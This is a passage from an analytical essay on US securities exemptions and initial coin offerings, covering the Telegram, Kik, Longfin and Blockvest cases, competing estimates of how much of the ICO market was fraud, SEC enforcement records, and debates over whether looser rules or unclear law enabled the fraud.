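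Because of that finding, Telegram lost its exemption. A seller using Rule 506(c) must take reasonable care that its buyers are not "underwriters", which here means people who buy a security to distribute it to the public. Every Telegram buyer had signed a statement denying any such plan. Castel gave these statements little weight because Telegram's plan required the buyers to resell. Telegram wanted the Gram to become the first mass-market cryptocurrency, and these 175 buyers were due to receive 58% of the supply. It did not matter that they were all wealthy and sophisticated, because Telegram never meant them to keep the Grams.

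In March 2020 Castel issued a preliminary injunction, finding that the SEC was likely to win. Telegram then asked him to let it deliver Grams to buyers outside the United States, and he refused in a second order in *SEC v. Telegram* (2020). In June Telegram settled without admitting wrongdoing. According to the SEC's *Telegram to Return $1.2 Billion to Investors and Pay $18.5 Million Penalty* (2020), it also had to notify the agency before issuing any digital asset in the next three years. The $1.2 billion it agreed to return was about 72% of what it had raised. It had already spent much of the rest on the blockchain and the messaging app.

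Castel did not decide whether a working Gram would be a security on its own, though he wrote that a cryptocurrency run by a decentralized community of users probably would not be. He did not need to decide, because he reasoned that the scheme had to be judged as a whole from the day the buyers paid. Another court could disagree, since a district judge's opinion does not bind other courts. But he relied on features that are also in the model SAFT that Batiz-Benet and colleagues published, namely a discount for early investors who are expected to sell to the public, so later sellers would have had trouble explaining why their version was different.

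### Kik

Kik Interactive ran another popular messaging app that made no money, and in 2017 it decided to raise $100 million by selling a token called Kin. From June to September 11, it used SAFTs to raise $50 million from 50 accredited investors, whose status an independent consultant had verified. The investors got a 30% discount and were due half their tokens when the public sale took effect and the other half a year later. On September 11, Kik filed Form D, claiming an exemption under Rule 506(c).

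The next day Kik opened a sale to the public. About 10,000 people paid a total of $49.2 million in the cryptocurrency Ether. When they received their Kin two weeks later, there was nothing to buy with it. They had some digital stickers and a digital wallet that showed their balance. Kik's chief executive had told one audience that people who set some Kin aside early "could make a lot of money".

Kik said that the public was buying a currency to use and that rules for investments did not apply. In *SEC v. Kik Interactive*, Judge Hellerstein (2020) held that the public sale was an unregistered sale of securities. The uses Kik advertised did not exist yet and would appear only if Kik built them.

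The private sale had looked like a model use of Rule 506(c), with verified buyers and a notice filed on time. Hellerstein found it unlawful too, because he decided that the private and public sales were one offering, and every sale in an offering must meet the exemption's conditions. He weighed five factors from the SEC's rules. The two sales were part of a single financing plan, had the same general purpose, took place almost back to back and gave buyers identical tokens. Only the form of payment differed, with dollars used in the private sale and Ether in the public one.

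Kik also argued that the term "investment contract" was too vague to enforce. The SEC had published no rules on cryptocurrencies, and its officials had made inconsistent public statements. Justice Frankfurter had worried about the same uncertainty in 1946. Hellerstein replied that the *Howey* test and the cases applying it gave enough warning, and that the government need not warn each industry separately. Some sympathy for Kik is fair, but it had less of an excuse than earlier token sellers because the DAO report came out seven weeks before Kik's public sale.

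The remedy against Kik was much lighter than the one against Telegram. The SEC had asked the court to make Kik hand over its gains, but the final judgment required a $5 million penalty and, for three years, 45 days' notice before Kik took part in issuing or selling any new token, according to Law Street Media's *Final Judgment Issued in SEC's Suit Against Kin ICO*. The SEC (2019) alleged when it sued that by June 2019 Kin was trading at about half the price the public had paid.

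Kik is a weaker test of the SAFT than Telegram. Batiz-Benet and colleagues wanted developers to finish the network before any token reached the public, but Kik delivered its Kin tokens before finishing its network. Telegram had at least planned to open a working blockchain.

The SEC charged Telegram and Kik only with failing to register, and neither judge found that buyers had been lied to, so the cases don't show how common fraud was among token sellers. In both, a company used a legal theory to stretch a rule and lost in court. How much the rulings protected the public depended on timing. The SEC had contacted Telegram by February 2018, before the company filed its first Form D, and the blockchain took more than a year and a half to build, so the court could stop Telegram from issuing its tokens, called Grams, before the public bought any. About 10,000 people held Kik's tokens three years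 before Judge Hellerstein ruled.

### False claims under the other exemptions

Longfin used Regulation A+ to sell ordinary shares, not tokens, but cryptocurrency was what attracted investors. Soon after its shares began trading on Nasdaq in December 2017, it announced that it was buying Ziddu.com, a supposed cryptocurrency business, from a company at least 92% owned by Longfin's chief executive, Venkata Meenavalli. The SEC alleged that Ziddu.com had no ascertainable value. Longfin's shares rose from a close of $5.39 to as high as $142.82 two trading days later, and its market value passed $3 billion.

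Regulation A is open only to companies based in the United States or Canada. The SEC (2019) alleged that Longfin got its offering cleared by falsely claiming to be managed from the United States, when its operations, assets and management were all offshore. Nasdaq also requires a minimum number of shareholders and publicly held shares. Longfin allegedly met these minimums by giving more than 400,000 free shares to insiders and affiliates and misreporting the numbers to the exchange. More than $66 million of its reported revenue for 2017, about 90% of the total, was allegedly fake.

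This false claim to an exemption succeeded even though Regulation A, unlike Rule 506(c), requires the SEC to review the offering before any sales. The reviewers read what the company files but don't normally visit its offices to see who is running it.

In a suit by Longfin's investors, Judge Denise Cote had no doubt that the company's Regulation A+ offering was an essential part of the fraud, according to Securities Regulation Daily's *Fraud claims against Longfin offering underwriter*. She dismissed the claims against the firm that handled the offering because she found it more convincing that Longfin had lied to the firm too.

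The SEC moved fairly quickly, and in April 2018 it obtained a freeze on more than $27 million that insiders had made by selling shares illegally (SEC 2018). Longfin shut down that November. The SEC later won a default judgment of nearly $6.8 million against it. Meenavalli agreed to a $232,000 penalty and a permanent ban on running a public company, without admitting or denying the charges. Federal prosecutors in New Jersey also indicted him for securities fraud.

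In October 2018 the SEC obtained an emergency order to stop Blockvest's planned ICO, alleging that the company and its founder, Reginald Buddy Ringgold III, had falsely told buyers that the SEC had approved the offering. They had also invented a regulator, the "Blockchain Exchange Commission", with a seal much like the SEC's and the same address as the SEC's headquarters.

The SEC does not approve investments, and telling buyers that it has approved one is illegal even when the offering is properly registered. Blockvest's claim was also false, but it was a claim of official approval, which no exemption provides. Such a lie works best on buyers who know that some token sales go through the SEC but don't know what that involves.

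The case also showed how much can depend on the definition of a security. In November 2018 Judge Gonzalo Curiel, in San Diego, declined to extend the order against Blockvest, which had used the SEC's seal without permission, partly because the SEC had not shown what the early buyers had read before paying. He reversed himself in February 2019 and granted an injunction under securities law, after looking at what Blockvest's website and promotional material had offered the public.

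In September 2021, more than five years after Regulation Crowdfunding took effect, the SEC brought the first fraud case involving the exemption. It sued Robert Shumake and several associates over two crowdfunding offerings for cannabis and hemp property businesses, neither of which involved tokens. The SEC alleged that Shumake hid his role because a past criminal conviction might have put investors off, and that he and his associates diverted investors' money to themselves. The same people used the exemption twice through different companies, raising about $1.9 million in total while each offering stayed under the $1.07 million cap.

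This claim was also false, because the rule requires issuers to tell investors who is behind an offering. The case tested the crowdfunding title's main safeguard, the registered website. The SEC also sued the site, TruCrowd, and its chief executive, alleging that they had ignored warning signs, including Shumake's criminal record. The cap and the limits on individual investments kept the losses far below Longfin's, but they could not make the website check whom it was dealing with.

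## How much of the initial coin offering market was fraud?

Published estimates of the share of ICOs that were fraudulent range from about 2% to 81%. The lowest estimate includes only cases that ended in a court finding, while the highest includes projects that people on message boards called scams. Most estimates that use a standard of proof between these two are close to 20%.

### Suspicion, evidence and proof

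Satis Group, a firm that advised companies on ICOs, produced the highest estimate. It classed 81% of ICOs as scams, 6% as failed and 5% as dead, and the remaining 8% reached an exchange, according to HotHardware's *Researchers Claims 81 Percent Of ICOs During The Past Year*. CryptoSlate quoted a later version in which 78% were scams and 15% reached an exchange.

*Cryptocurrencies & Initial Coin Offerings* (Liebau and Schueffel, 2019) reproduces Satis's definition of a scam. A project qualified if it invited people to invest with no intention of doing the promised development work, "and/or was deemed by the community" to be a scam on message boards, websites or other online sources. The "and/or" meant that a project could be classified as a scam based on its online reputation alone.

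*Wall Street Journal* reporters Shane Shifflett and Coulter Jones, who discussed their work on Knowledge at Wharton, reviewed documents from 1,450 ICOs for red flags that anyone could check and found them in 271, or 19%. At least 124 had faked or hidden their team members, 111 had copied parts of their white papers (the documents describing the project to investors), 48 had no working website and 25 guaranteed a return, according to The Next Web's *1 in every 5 ICOs is phony, WSJ study finds* (2018). Some ICOs had more than one of these problems.

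The *Journal* also found 513 suspicious offerings in a larger count of 3,300, or 16%, which The Block's *WSJ* describes. It compared sentences across white papers, ran reverse image searches on photographs of supposed staff, and looked for phrases such as "nothing to lose". These signs do not prove fraud, because honest issuers also copied white papers to save on legal fees. The plagiarism test would also have missed a careful fraudster who wrote original text.

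Another group of researchers searched Google for reports that fraud had happened in 1,393 ICOs that ended between September 2016 and July 2018, combining each project's name with words such as "fraud", "scam" and "phishing". They called a case suspected if reputable media reported fraudulent conduct, and confirmed if a government agency or the issuer acknowledged the fraud or if the issuer stopped communicating soon after collecting the money. They found 274 cases, or 20% of the ICOs.

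The most common type was phishing, or tricking buyers into paying the wrong person. The culprit was often an outsider, so the issuers of many of the 274 offerings were themselves victims. In July 2017 an attacker changed the payment address on the website of CoinDash, an Israeli project, and collected 43,000 Ether in seven minutes. The attacker later returned 30,000. Issuers vanished with the money in 25 confirmed and 21 suspected cases.

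Liebau and Schueffel applied the strictest standard. They searched a large news database for any mention of a scam or fraud involving the 45 public ICOs completed in 2016, leaving out The DAO because of its size, and found three such projects (6.7%). Two of them faced lawsuits, and a court found fraud in only one, Bitconnect, which is 2.2% of the sample. They chose 2016 to give victims time to sue, but their sample therefore predates the 2017 boom. Small projects that cheated a few dozen people may never have reached a newspaper or a court, so 2.2% is best read as a minimum.

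### Estimating the scams nobody reported

Phua, Sang and colleagues studied the largest sample, 5,935 ICOs, in *Don't trust, verify*. Each month from August 2018 to August 2019, they copied the details issuers had posted on five websites that advertise ICOs to the public. Few of these issuers had filed with the SEC. The researchers found Form D notices for 77, Regulation A filings for two and crowdfunding filings for eight.

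In 34% of the sample, at least one of 13 basic facts differed between websites. AdHive, for example, gave the maximum it would raise as about $17.5 million on one site and $12 million on two others. The 34% is a rate of contradictions, not of fraud. To count scams, Phua and colleagues started with allegations on DeadCoins, a site where users report failed and fraudulent tokens, and kept only those that a regulator, the press or an online forum also mentioned. That left 115 alleged scams, or 1.9%.

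To estimate how many scams had gone unreported, they fitted two equations together, one for the chance that an ICO is a scam and one for the chance that a scam is detected. Separating these chances requires a factor that affects only one of them. They assumed that enthusiasm for cryptocurrency, measured for instance by Bitcoin's recent return, attracts scammers but does not affect detection. Depending on the measure of enthusiasm, between 21% and 39% of the ICOs were probably scams.

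The assumption is questionable because people who buy in a boom and lose money in the crash that follows have more reason to complain, which would make scams launched at such times easier to detect. The wide range of estimates also calls for caution, since all four versions of the model used the same ICOs. Still, unlike simple counts, the method addresses the problem that many victims never report anything.

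| Count | Offerings and period | What counted | Share of offerings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satis Group | ICOs of 2017 and 2018 | No intention to build the project, or a reputation online as a scam | 78–81% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 1,450, reviewed in 2018 | Red flags in the documents | 19% |
| *Wall Street Journal*, larger count | 3,300 | Red flags in the documents | 16% |
| Search of media and official reports | 1,393, from 2016 to 2018 | Suspected or confirmed fraud, including fraud by outsiders | 20% |
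| Phua and colleagues, reported scams | 5,935, from 2018 to 2019 | An allegation with a second source | 1.9% |
| Phua and colleagues, model | The same 5,935 | Scams, including those nobody reported | 21–39% |
| Liebau and Schueffel | 45, from 2016 | A court finding of fraud | 2.2% |

Failure is easily confused with fraud, because a buyer whose token is worthless may not care whether the founders were dishonest or incompetent. According to a Bitcoin.com survey reported by Morris (2018), 142 of 902 ICOs from 2017 failed before raising any money and another 276 failed afterward, a failure rate of 46% within about a year. But new technology companies also fail often. Liebau and Schueffel cite research on more than 11,000 new American technology companies, in which only 36% of those with at least five full-time employees survived four years.

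### Why the share of money was so much smaller

Satis's finding that four out of five ICOs were scams attracted the most attention, but it also found that scams took only 11% of the roughly $12 billion raised, according to Coinspeaker's *81% of the Initial Coin Offerings Launched Since 2017*. The two figures are compatible if most scams were small. Suppose there were 1,000 offerings, a round number chosen for illustration:

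| | Scams | Other offerings |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 800 | 200 |
| Share of $12 billion | 11%, or $1.32 billion | 89%, or $10.68 billion |
| Average raised | $1.65 million | $53.4 million |

Most of the projects in this example were scams, but most of the money went to legitimate ones, because the average legitimate offering raised about 32 times as much as the average scam.

Even $1.65 million overstates how much the typical scam took. CoinGeek gives Satis's totals as $11.9 billion raised and $1.34 billion taken by scams, and attributes $660 million to Pincoin in Vietnam, $600 million to AriseBank in the United States and about $50 million to Savedroid in Germany. Those three account for $1.31 billion, so the other 797 scams in the example would have taken about $30 million in total, or less than $40,000 each. The real figure could be lower still, since $30 million is within the rounding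 error of the totals.

BGR's *Non-Bombshell Report Finds 4 Out Of Every 5 ICOs Are A Scam* states that the earlier version of the study covered only ICOs with a market value above $50 million. If that were true of the whole sample, hundreds of scams could hardly have raised so little, so the limit may have applied only to some of the categories.

### Pincoin and AriseBank

Because three schemes account for nearly all the money, Satis's 11% is only as good as the figures for those three.

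The Pincoin case became public on April 8, 2018, when dozens of people gathered outside Modern Tech's offices in Ho Chi Minh City and accused the company of fraud. Modern Tech had sold two tokens, Pincoin and Ifan. According to Tuoi Tre News (2018), it promoted Ifan as a way for fans to pay celebrities and told investors that both tokens would soar in value. DW reported that it also promised monthly interest, with more for customers who recruited others.

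Viet Nam News put the total at 15 trillion dong, about $666 million, from 32,000 people. City officials asked the police to investigate, and the prime minister ordered six ministries to deal with the case. These reports record accusations at the start of an investigation, not a court's finding, and *Ifan And Pincoin ICOs Duped Vietnamese Investors for $660 Million* (Shome, 2018) includes the caveat "if the claims are true". The sum covers both Ifan and Pincoin, although Satis's total lists it under Pincoin alone.

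AriseBank's chief executive, Jared Rice, claimed that its ICO had raised $600 million within a few weeks, which federal prosecutors alleged in their indictment was false (U.S. Department of Justice). Hundreds of investors had paid about $4.25 million, less than 1% of that amount. Rice also advertised the "first decentralized banking platform", with federally insured accounts and Visa cards, none of which existed. He spent investors' money on hotels, food and a family lawyer. He pleaded guilty to securities fraud in March 2019, and a judge later sentenced him to five years in prison and ordered him to pay $4,258,073 in restitution, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cryptocurrency CEO Sentenced to Five Years in $4 Million Crypto Scheme* (2021).

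Correcting AriseBank's figure changes the whole estimate:

| Treatment of the two schemes | Taken by scams | Share of all money raised |
|---|---|---|
| Satis's figures | $1.34 billion | 11% |
| AriseBank at $4.25 million | $744 million | 6.6% |
| AriseBank at $4.25 million, Pincoin left out | $84 million | 0.8% |

Leaving out Pincoin would understate the fraud, because tens of thousands of people seem to have lost money. But the unproven Pincoin figure makes up 89% of the corrected total.

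Other samples suggest fraud took a larger share. The 271 offerings with red flags in the *Journal*'s review had raised about $1 billion of a total close to $5 billion, according to investingLive's *WSJ* (2018). That is about 20%, almost the same as their share by number. MIT Technology Review reported that investors had claimed losses of up to $273 million from those offerings.

In the sample of 1,393 ICOs, the fraudulent ones raised $41.4 million on average, compared with $18.8 million for the whole sample. This is partly because the count of frauds includes successful projects that hackers attacked, and thieves have more reason to attack a project with more money. The researchers could also find the amount raised for only 61% of the offerings, and a large fraud is more likely than a small one to make the news. The averages measure the amount raised, which can be much more than the amount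 stolen.

The highest estimate of losses, about $12 billion, comes from Phua and colleagues, who multiplied 5,935 ICOs by an average of $5.07 million each and assumed that 40% were scams. Using 21%, the low end of their range, gives about $6 billion. Both calculations assume that scams raised as much on average as honest projects. If scams took only 11% of the money, as Satis estimated, the loss would be about $3.3 billion. Any total for ICO fraud depends on an assumption about how much the average undetected scam collected, which nobody has measured.

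### Could investors have spotted the frauds?

American securities law is based on disclosure, but in the sample of 1,393 ICOs, the information that issuers volunteered did little to help buyers avoid fraud. Of the fraudulent offerings, 28.5% explained how they would spend the money, compared with 45.4% of the others. Fraudulent offerings were also less likely to have a soft cap, a minimum amount that the sale must raise or buyers get their money back. But neither difference was reliable after controlling for other characteristics, including the amount raised.

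Issuers who published their code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, were about 7 percentage points more likely to suffer or commit fraud. The difference came from outside attackers, who could study the code for weaknesses or use the details to impersonate the project. Issuers who published their code were not more likely to commit fraud themselves.

These results fit a market where nobody checks the documents. A fraudster can describe a budget as easily as an honest founder can. Benebit's promoters used photographs of staff from a British school on their team page and collected $2.7 million before anyone noticed. Phua and colleagues got better results by comparing an issuer's statements with each other. An ICO with at least one contradiction between listing sites had more than three times the risk of becoming a reported scam. Each additional contradiction raised the risk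 by 14%, after controlling for the number of listing sites and the ICO's start date. Contradictions about simple matters such as dates and accepted currencies were the most informative.

They also found that a celebrity endorsement was associated with more than 25 times the risk. But few ICOs had one, and famous promoters bring publicity, which makes a scam more likely to be reported. The figure therefore probably overstates how much more often celebrities promoted scams.

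A contradiction is still a poor test of whether any single offering was fraudulent, because only about 4% of the ICOs with a contradiction became reported scams, compared with 1% of the rest.

### Why a scammer might want to look careless

Phua and colleagues explain such obvious mistakes as a way for fraudsters to choose victims, much like the absurd story in the Nigerian prince email. The mistakes drive away careful people, who would otherwise take up a scammer's time with questions and then decline to invest.

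Let *z* be the share of naive people in the audience, *G* the profit from each of them, and *C* the cost of dealing with each careful person. If the scammer tries to attract everyone, the average profit per person is *zG* − (1 − *z*)*C*, which is positive only if *z* is greater than *C*/(*G* + *C*). If one person in a thousand is naive and worth $500, the scammer can spend at most about 50 cents on each careful person. Contradictory details drive careful people away before the scammer spends anything on them. They also put off some naive people, so the scammer gains by adding contradictions only until the profit lost from naive people exceeds the savings on careful ones.

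The researchers examined cryptocurrency wallets, the accounts that hold tokens on the Ethereum blockchain, to see who bought. The typical wallet holding tokens from a contradictory ICO was worth 60% less than one holding tokens from a consistent ICO, held about 20% fewer kinds of token and made 9% fewer transactions. The Reddit forums for contradictory ICOs also had 47% fewer questions. A wallet may not reflect its owner's wealth or experience, since a rich and experienced investor can keep several small ones, but together these differences suggest that contradictory ICOs attracted poorer and less experienced investors.

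Carelessness could also explain the contradictions in ICO listings, but Phua and colleagues found evidence against this. Contradictions clustered among ICOs that shared paid advisers, and issuers with contradictory listings were no less likely to publish their code or have it audited. New ICOs also had 16% fewer contradictions for each additional news article about American enforcement in the previous month, while existing issuers did not correct theirs any faster. If the news had only made issuers more careful, the existing ones should have fixed their mistakes too. This is good evidence that some of the contradictions were deliberate, but it cannot show how many. The advisers linked to contradictory listings still went on to get more work.

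Some buyers may have known the odds and bought anyway. Liebau and Schueffel calculated that investing $1,000 in every ICO of 2016 would have returned about 600% in two years, because a few tokens rose enormously. Phua and colleagues compare ICOs to lottery tickets for this reason, and note that the raw figures overstate the loss from a scam for a person who would otherwise have gambled the money. That argument is weaker for buyers who believed they were investing in a real company, and scammers look for such buyers.

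### What the SEC did, and what investors got back

The SEC brought 94 cases over ICOs from 2017 to 2024, according to figures in Cornerstone Research's *SEC Cryptocurrency Enforcement*. It alleged fraud in 59 of them. The rest, such as those against Telegram and Kik, concerned only registration or other rules.

| Year | Alleging fraud | Not alleging fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
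| 2018 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 2019 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| 2020 | 11 | 8 | 19 |
| 2021 | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| 2022 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 2023 | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| 2024 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

These numbers are weak evidence of how common fraud was. Many ICOs had no connection to the United States, and the SEC did not try to pursue every offender among those that did. Its 2018 enforcement report described "a focus on cases that deliver strong and clear messages" (SEC). Roberts (2018) reported that the SEC had opened dozens of investigations into ICOs and digital assets that year.

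Of the 94 cases, 83 came in 2019 or later, after the boom, although some of those concerned later sales. How long buyers waited for enforcement depended largely on the kind of case. The SEC can ask a court for an emergency order when it suspects ongoing fraud, which let it halt AriseBank's sale in January 2018 and stop Blockvest before its public sale began. It sued Kik almost 21 months after the public sale, and Telegram about 19 months after its last private sale. Criminal cases took longer still, and Rice was sentenced more than three years after the SEC halted AriseBank's sale.

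Two cases account for most of the money that courts and the SEC ordered people to pay. Cornerstone Research puts the total for all cryptocurrency cases from 2013 to 2024 at $7.84 billion, of which 86% was repayment of gains plus interest, and the rest penalties. Of this total, $4.55 billion came from a settlement with Terraform Labs and its founder, Do Kwon, after a jury found them liable for fraud, and $1.24 billion came from Telegram. All the other cases add up to about $2 billion.

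Phua and colleagues give a much smaller figure for token offerings alone. By December 2022 the SEC had acted against 64 offerings, with judgments totaling $354.5 million, including $295.8 million in refunds to investors. This total must leave out Telegram's settlement, which was more than three times as large. Telegram's refund went to wealthy buyers in a case that did not involve fraud. Kik had sold tokens to the public but had to pay only a penalty.

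An order to pay also doesn't guarantee that investors get their money back. Rice owed his investors $4.26 million after spending much of their money on himself. In fiscal 2018, the SEC obtained orders for nearly $4 billion and returned $794 million to investors across all its cases, not just those involving ICOs, according to Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC Enforcement Division Annual Report Emphasizes Continuing Focus on Retail Investors*. Money can reach investors years after an order, so the two amounts don't match case by case, but they give a sense of the gap.

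The SEC brought 13 cryptocurrency cases in 2025, down from 33 in 2024, and dismissed seven existing ones under its new chairman, Paul Atkins, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Cryptocurrency Enforcement Declined in First Year of Atkins Administration*. All eight cases it started under Atkins alleged fraud, so a seller who breaks the registration rules but tells buyers the truth now faces less risk of an SEC lawsuit than Kik did.

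## Did the looser rules cause the fraud?

There is no direct way to measure how much fraud the exemptions added, because nobody can observe the 2017 boom under the law of 1995. People explain the fraud in three ways. Some blame the exemptions. Others think the exemptions hardly mattered, because most fraudulent sellers never used them. A third group blames the SEC for leaving the law unclear and then enforcing it late. The available counts allow at least a partial test of each explanation.

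### Did the exemptions open the door?

The argument against the exemptions builds on warnings that Congress heard in 2011. Once Rule 506(c) took effect, advertising an unregistered investment was no longer a sign that the seller was breaking the law. On this view, by 2017 a stranger selling unregistered tokens on a website no longer looked unusual, and hardly anyone was checking such sales.

Yuliya Guseva's *When the Means Undermine the End* supports part of this argument, although it mainly criticizes the SEC. Guseva, a law professor at Rutgers, points out that private sellers disclose very little and face less liability for misstatements than they would in a registered offering. The wealth test is a particularly poor guide to who understands technology. In Guseva's example, a retired musician worth $1.2 million can buy into a private token sale, but a doctoral student in computer engineering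 who could read the code cannot, because the student has little money.

That explains how an accredited investor might lose money in a bad exempt offering, but it does not show that fraudsters chose exempt offerings, and very few seem to have done so. Phua and colleagues found filings under the three exemptions for at most 87 of their 5,935 ICOs, or 1.5%. Their lowest estimate of the scam rate, 21%, implies about 1,250 scams. Even if all 87 had been scams, they would have made up only 7% of the scams. The sample comes from websites that advertise to the general public, so it misses token sales made privately to a few wealthy investors. Those sales were less likely to reach ordinary buyers, however.

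The exemptions could still have done harm indirectly, by making buyers less wary, and this is harder to rule out. Blockvest's false claim of SEC approval, for instance, would have been less believable if no token seller had ever dealt with the SEC. But companies raise only about 6% of their Rule 506 money through the version that allows advertising, so most people have probably seen few such advertisements. That version had also been in force for more than three years before token sales took off. And the largest alleged scheme, Pincoin and Ifan, sold to 32,000 people in Vietnam, where American advertising rules are unlikely to have made much difference.

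The looser rules also weakened regulators less than it might seem. The SEC had to start checking whether sellers had verified their buyers, and according to Guseva it brought a case over errors in this verification against SimplyVital Health, which had held an ICO. But most token sellers claimed no exemption, and their public sales were illegal in 2017, just as they would have been in 2011. The difficulty in those cases was proving that the token was a security, and the JOBS Act did not change the definition of a security.

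### Sellers who needed no exemption

Defenders of the looser rules can say that the boom would have happened without them, since many sellers were outside the United States. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (Sharma, Bhatt and Giri, 2026) covers 2,276 ICOs from 2014 to 2021. European issuers launched 1,117, or 49%, and no European country had a JOBS Act.

These are counts of ICOs, not frauds, and they probably leave out many frauds. Sharma and colleagues dropped projects whose launch date or location they could not verify, and these likely included projects with invented teams. They also assigned each project to the country where it had registered a legal entity, if they could find one. A team working in California through a Swiss foundation would therefore count as European.

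Europe was also permissive. Switzerland's financial regulator published guidelines that sorted tokens into types, and it gave issuers individual assessments. Malta, Gibraltar and Liechtenstein passed laws meant to attract blockchain companies, and the European Union's authorities issued non-binding warnings. So the European numbers are good evidence that a token boom did not need the American exemptions, but showing that permissive rules in general are harmless would require a comparison with strict countries.

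### The DAO Report and where issuers went

The DAO raised about $150 million in May 2016 from buyers who expected a share of the profits from projects it would fund. They could vote on the projects, but the SEC concluded in its report of July 25, 2017, that the votes gave them little real control and that they depended on The DAO's founders and "curators", who controlled which proposals investors saw. That was enough to meet the *Howey* test. Rizvi and Moore noted that week in *SEC Issues Landmark Report on Blockchain Fundraising* that the SEC had not classed all tokens as securities or taken a position on Ethereum's own 2014 token sale. They thought it unclear how far the SEC's reasoning covered tokens that people would actually use.

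The warning was imprecise, but most sellers had at least the chance to read it, since 89% of the ICOs in Sharma and colleagues' records took place in July 2017 or later.

Sharma and colleagues asked whether issuers responded by going elsewhere. They divided the world into eight regions and compared Europe's monthly ICOs before and after the report with those of the average other region. Their totals give these figures:

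| | ICOs a month, January 2014 to June 2017 | ICOs a month, July 2017 to December 2021 | Increase | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 2.6 | 18.7 | 16.1 | 7.2 times |
| Average of the seven other regions | 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5.4 times |

Sharma and colleagues subtract 2.2 from 16.1 to get their main result, that Europe gained about 14 ICOs a month relative to other regions. Europe already had 43% of ICOs before the report, so by this method it would have gained the most even if every region had grown at the same rate. At the other regions' growth rate, Europe would have launched about 14 ICOs a month instead of 18.7, a difference of between four and five. They also ran proportional versions and still found a statistically significant rise, so Europe probably did gain some ground, but much less than 14 ICOs a month. When they left out Switzerland, Britain, Malta and other European crypto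 centers, their main estimate fell from 14 to under 6.

The same calculation for North America gives a gain of about 1.3 a month. Issuers therefore do not seem to have left in large numbers, although American issuance might have grown faster without the report. Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the report caused the shift, and warn that other events around the same time could have contributed.

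Two of those events were in Asia. China banned ICOs in early September 2017, and South Korea announced a ban later that month. Both came within ten weeks of the DAO Report, so a comparison that treats everything after July 2017 as one period can't separate their effects from the report's. Asia still had the second-largest relative gain, about 4.4 ICOs a month. Issuers who could not sell from China could presumably register elsewhere in the region. Sharma and colleagues cite Bellavitis, Cumming and Vanacker, who found that restrictions in one country were associated with short-run increases in token sales elsewhere.

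These studies track where issuers were, but fraud harms buyers, so the bans are only a partial comparison. A ban could fail to reduce the world's supply of ICOs and still protect people in the country that imposed it, for instance by closing local exchanges or stopping local promotion. Testing this would require comparing Chinese or Korean buyers' losses before and after the bans with losses over the same period in similar countries.

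### Did enforcement push issuers out of sight?

Guseva argues that the SEC's attempt to give buyers more information left them with less. Issuers facing lawsuits found registration too slow and expensive, so they chose private sales that required almost no disclosure.

Guseva compiled two datasets by hand. The first covers 87 SEC cases involving cryptocurrency from mid-2017 to the end of 2020. The SEC alleged fraud in 41 of them, and Guseva considers those cases justified. Another 24 mainly concerned registration and led to about $1.4 billion in penalties and repayments, most of it from Telegram. The second dataset covers filings for token sales from January 2017 to July 2021, excluding investment funds and ordinary shares in token form. It contains 262 Form D notices and only 13 filings for registered or Regulation A offerings.

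| Year | Form D notices | Registered or Regulation A filings | Resolved SEC cases, without Telegram | Average paid per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 24 | 0 | 5 | $4.6 million |
| 2018 | 151 | 8 | 15 | $1.8 million |
| 2019 | 47 | 4 | 18 | $6.0 million |
| 2020 | 23 | 1 | 10 | $11.5 million |
| 2021, to July | 17 | 0 | not covered | not covered |

Guseva's yearly totals are about half of MarketWatch's, but both rise steeply in 2018. Guseva links that rise to the DAO Report and to a December 2017 order against Munchee, a token seller that had to return its buyers' money. Form D notices rose from an average of 4.8 a month in the second half of 2017 to 16.3 a month in the first half of 2018.

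The public routes did go badly for those who tried them. Four companies filed to register, and three withdrew. The fourth, INX, waited a year for clearance. Regulators cleared only three Regulation A token offerings. Blockstack, which made one of them, sought $28 million in cash and raised $15.5 million. Its board then had to keep reviewing whether its tokens were still securities, because the ordinary reporting rules have no procedure for an investment that stops being a security.

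So issuers who filed anything overwhelmingly chose private sales, but it is much less certain that enforcement made them do so. Most American companies that raise money choose private sales anyway, and Guseva has no comparison group of issuers beyond the SEC's reach. Form D notices could also have risen in early 2018 because the whole token market was booming. They fell in 2019 and 2020, while the average amount paid per case rose to more than six times its 2018 level. Guseva reasonably attributes that fall to the general decline in ICOs, but if the market explains the fall, it could also explain the earlier rise in notices.

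Whether buyers ended up with less information depends on what the issuers would otherwise have done. For most issuers, the realistic alternative to filing Form D was an unregistered public sale with a white paper that nobody had checked, so buyers lost very little reliable information when the sales became private. Private sales also kept ordinary buyers out, at least until the first investors resold.

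Guseva also reports preliminary work with Irena Hutton and Hang Miao on the prices of 2,800 cryptocurrencies. Enforcement news began to push prices down in about mid-2019, when the SEC shifted from fraud cases to registration cases. Guseva takes this as a sign that the market welcomed the first kind of case but not the second. However, prices could fall because holders lost something useful or because they learned that an asset was never legal to sell, and the data don't distinguish between these explanations.

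Neither dataset measures how much fraud occurred, so they can't show whether enforcement raised or lowered it. The Ripple Impact Fund helped pay for the research, and the SEC was suing Ripple Labs over registration when the article came out. That is a reason to examine the interpretation closely, though anyone can check the public filings.

### Unclear law, late enforcement and speed

Some SEC commissioners made a related complaint. Hester Peirce called the agency's approach "regulation by enforcement". In a 2023 speech that the SEC quotes in its August 2026 proposal, she estimated that the agency would need almost 400 years to work through all the tokens it might consider securities. Once in effect, a rule would have covered every new sale.

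Unclear law is a good explanation for why honest companies failed to register but a poor one for fraud, because a seller who invents a team of engineers knows that this is a lie, whatever the *Howey* test means. Any connection would have to be indirect. If honest sellers had no practical way to register, buyers could not use a missing registration to identify dishonest ones. This is plausible, since there were only four successful public filings in more than four years. But registration would have helped only buyers who checked for it, and Benebit's buyers did not even notice that its staff photographs were copied.

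Late enforcement is more directly connected to fraud, because a scam collects more money the longer it stays open. The SEC brought only seven ICO fraud cases in 2017 and 2018 combined. But it halted AriseBank and Blockvest with emergency orders under existing law, so it could act without new rules when it knew about a fraud. It seems to have lacked investigators and leads more than legal powers, although the case counts alone don't prove that.

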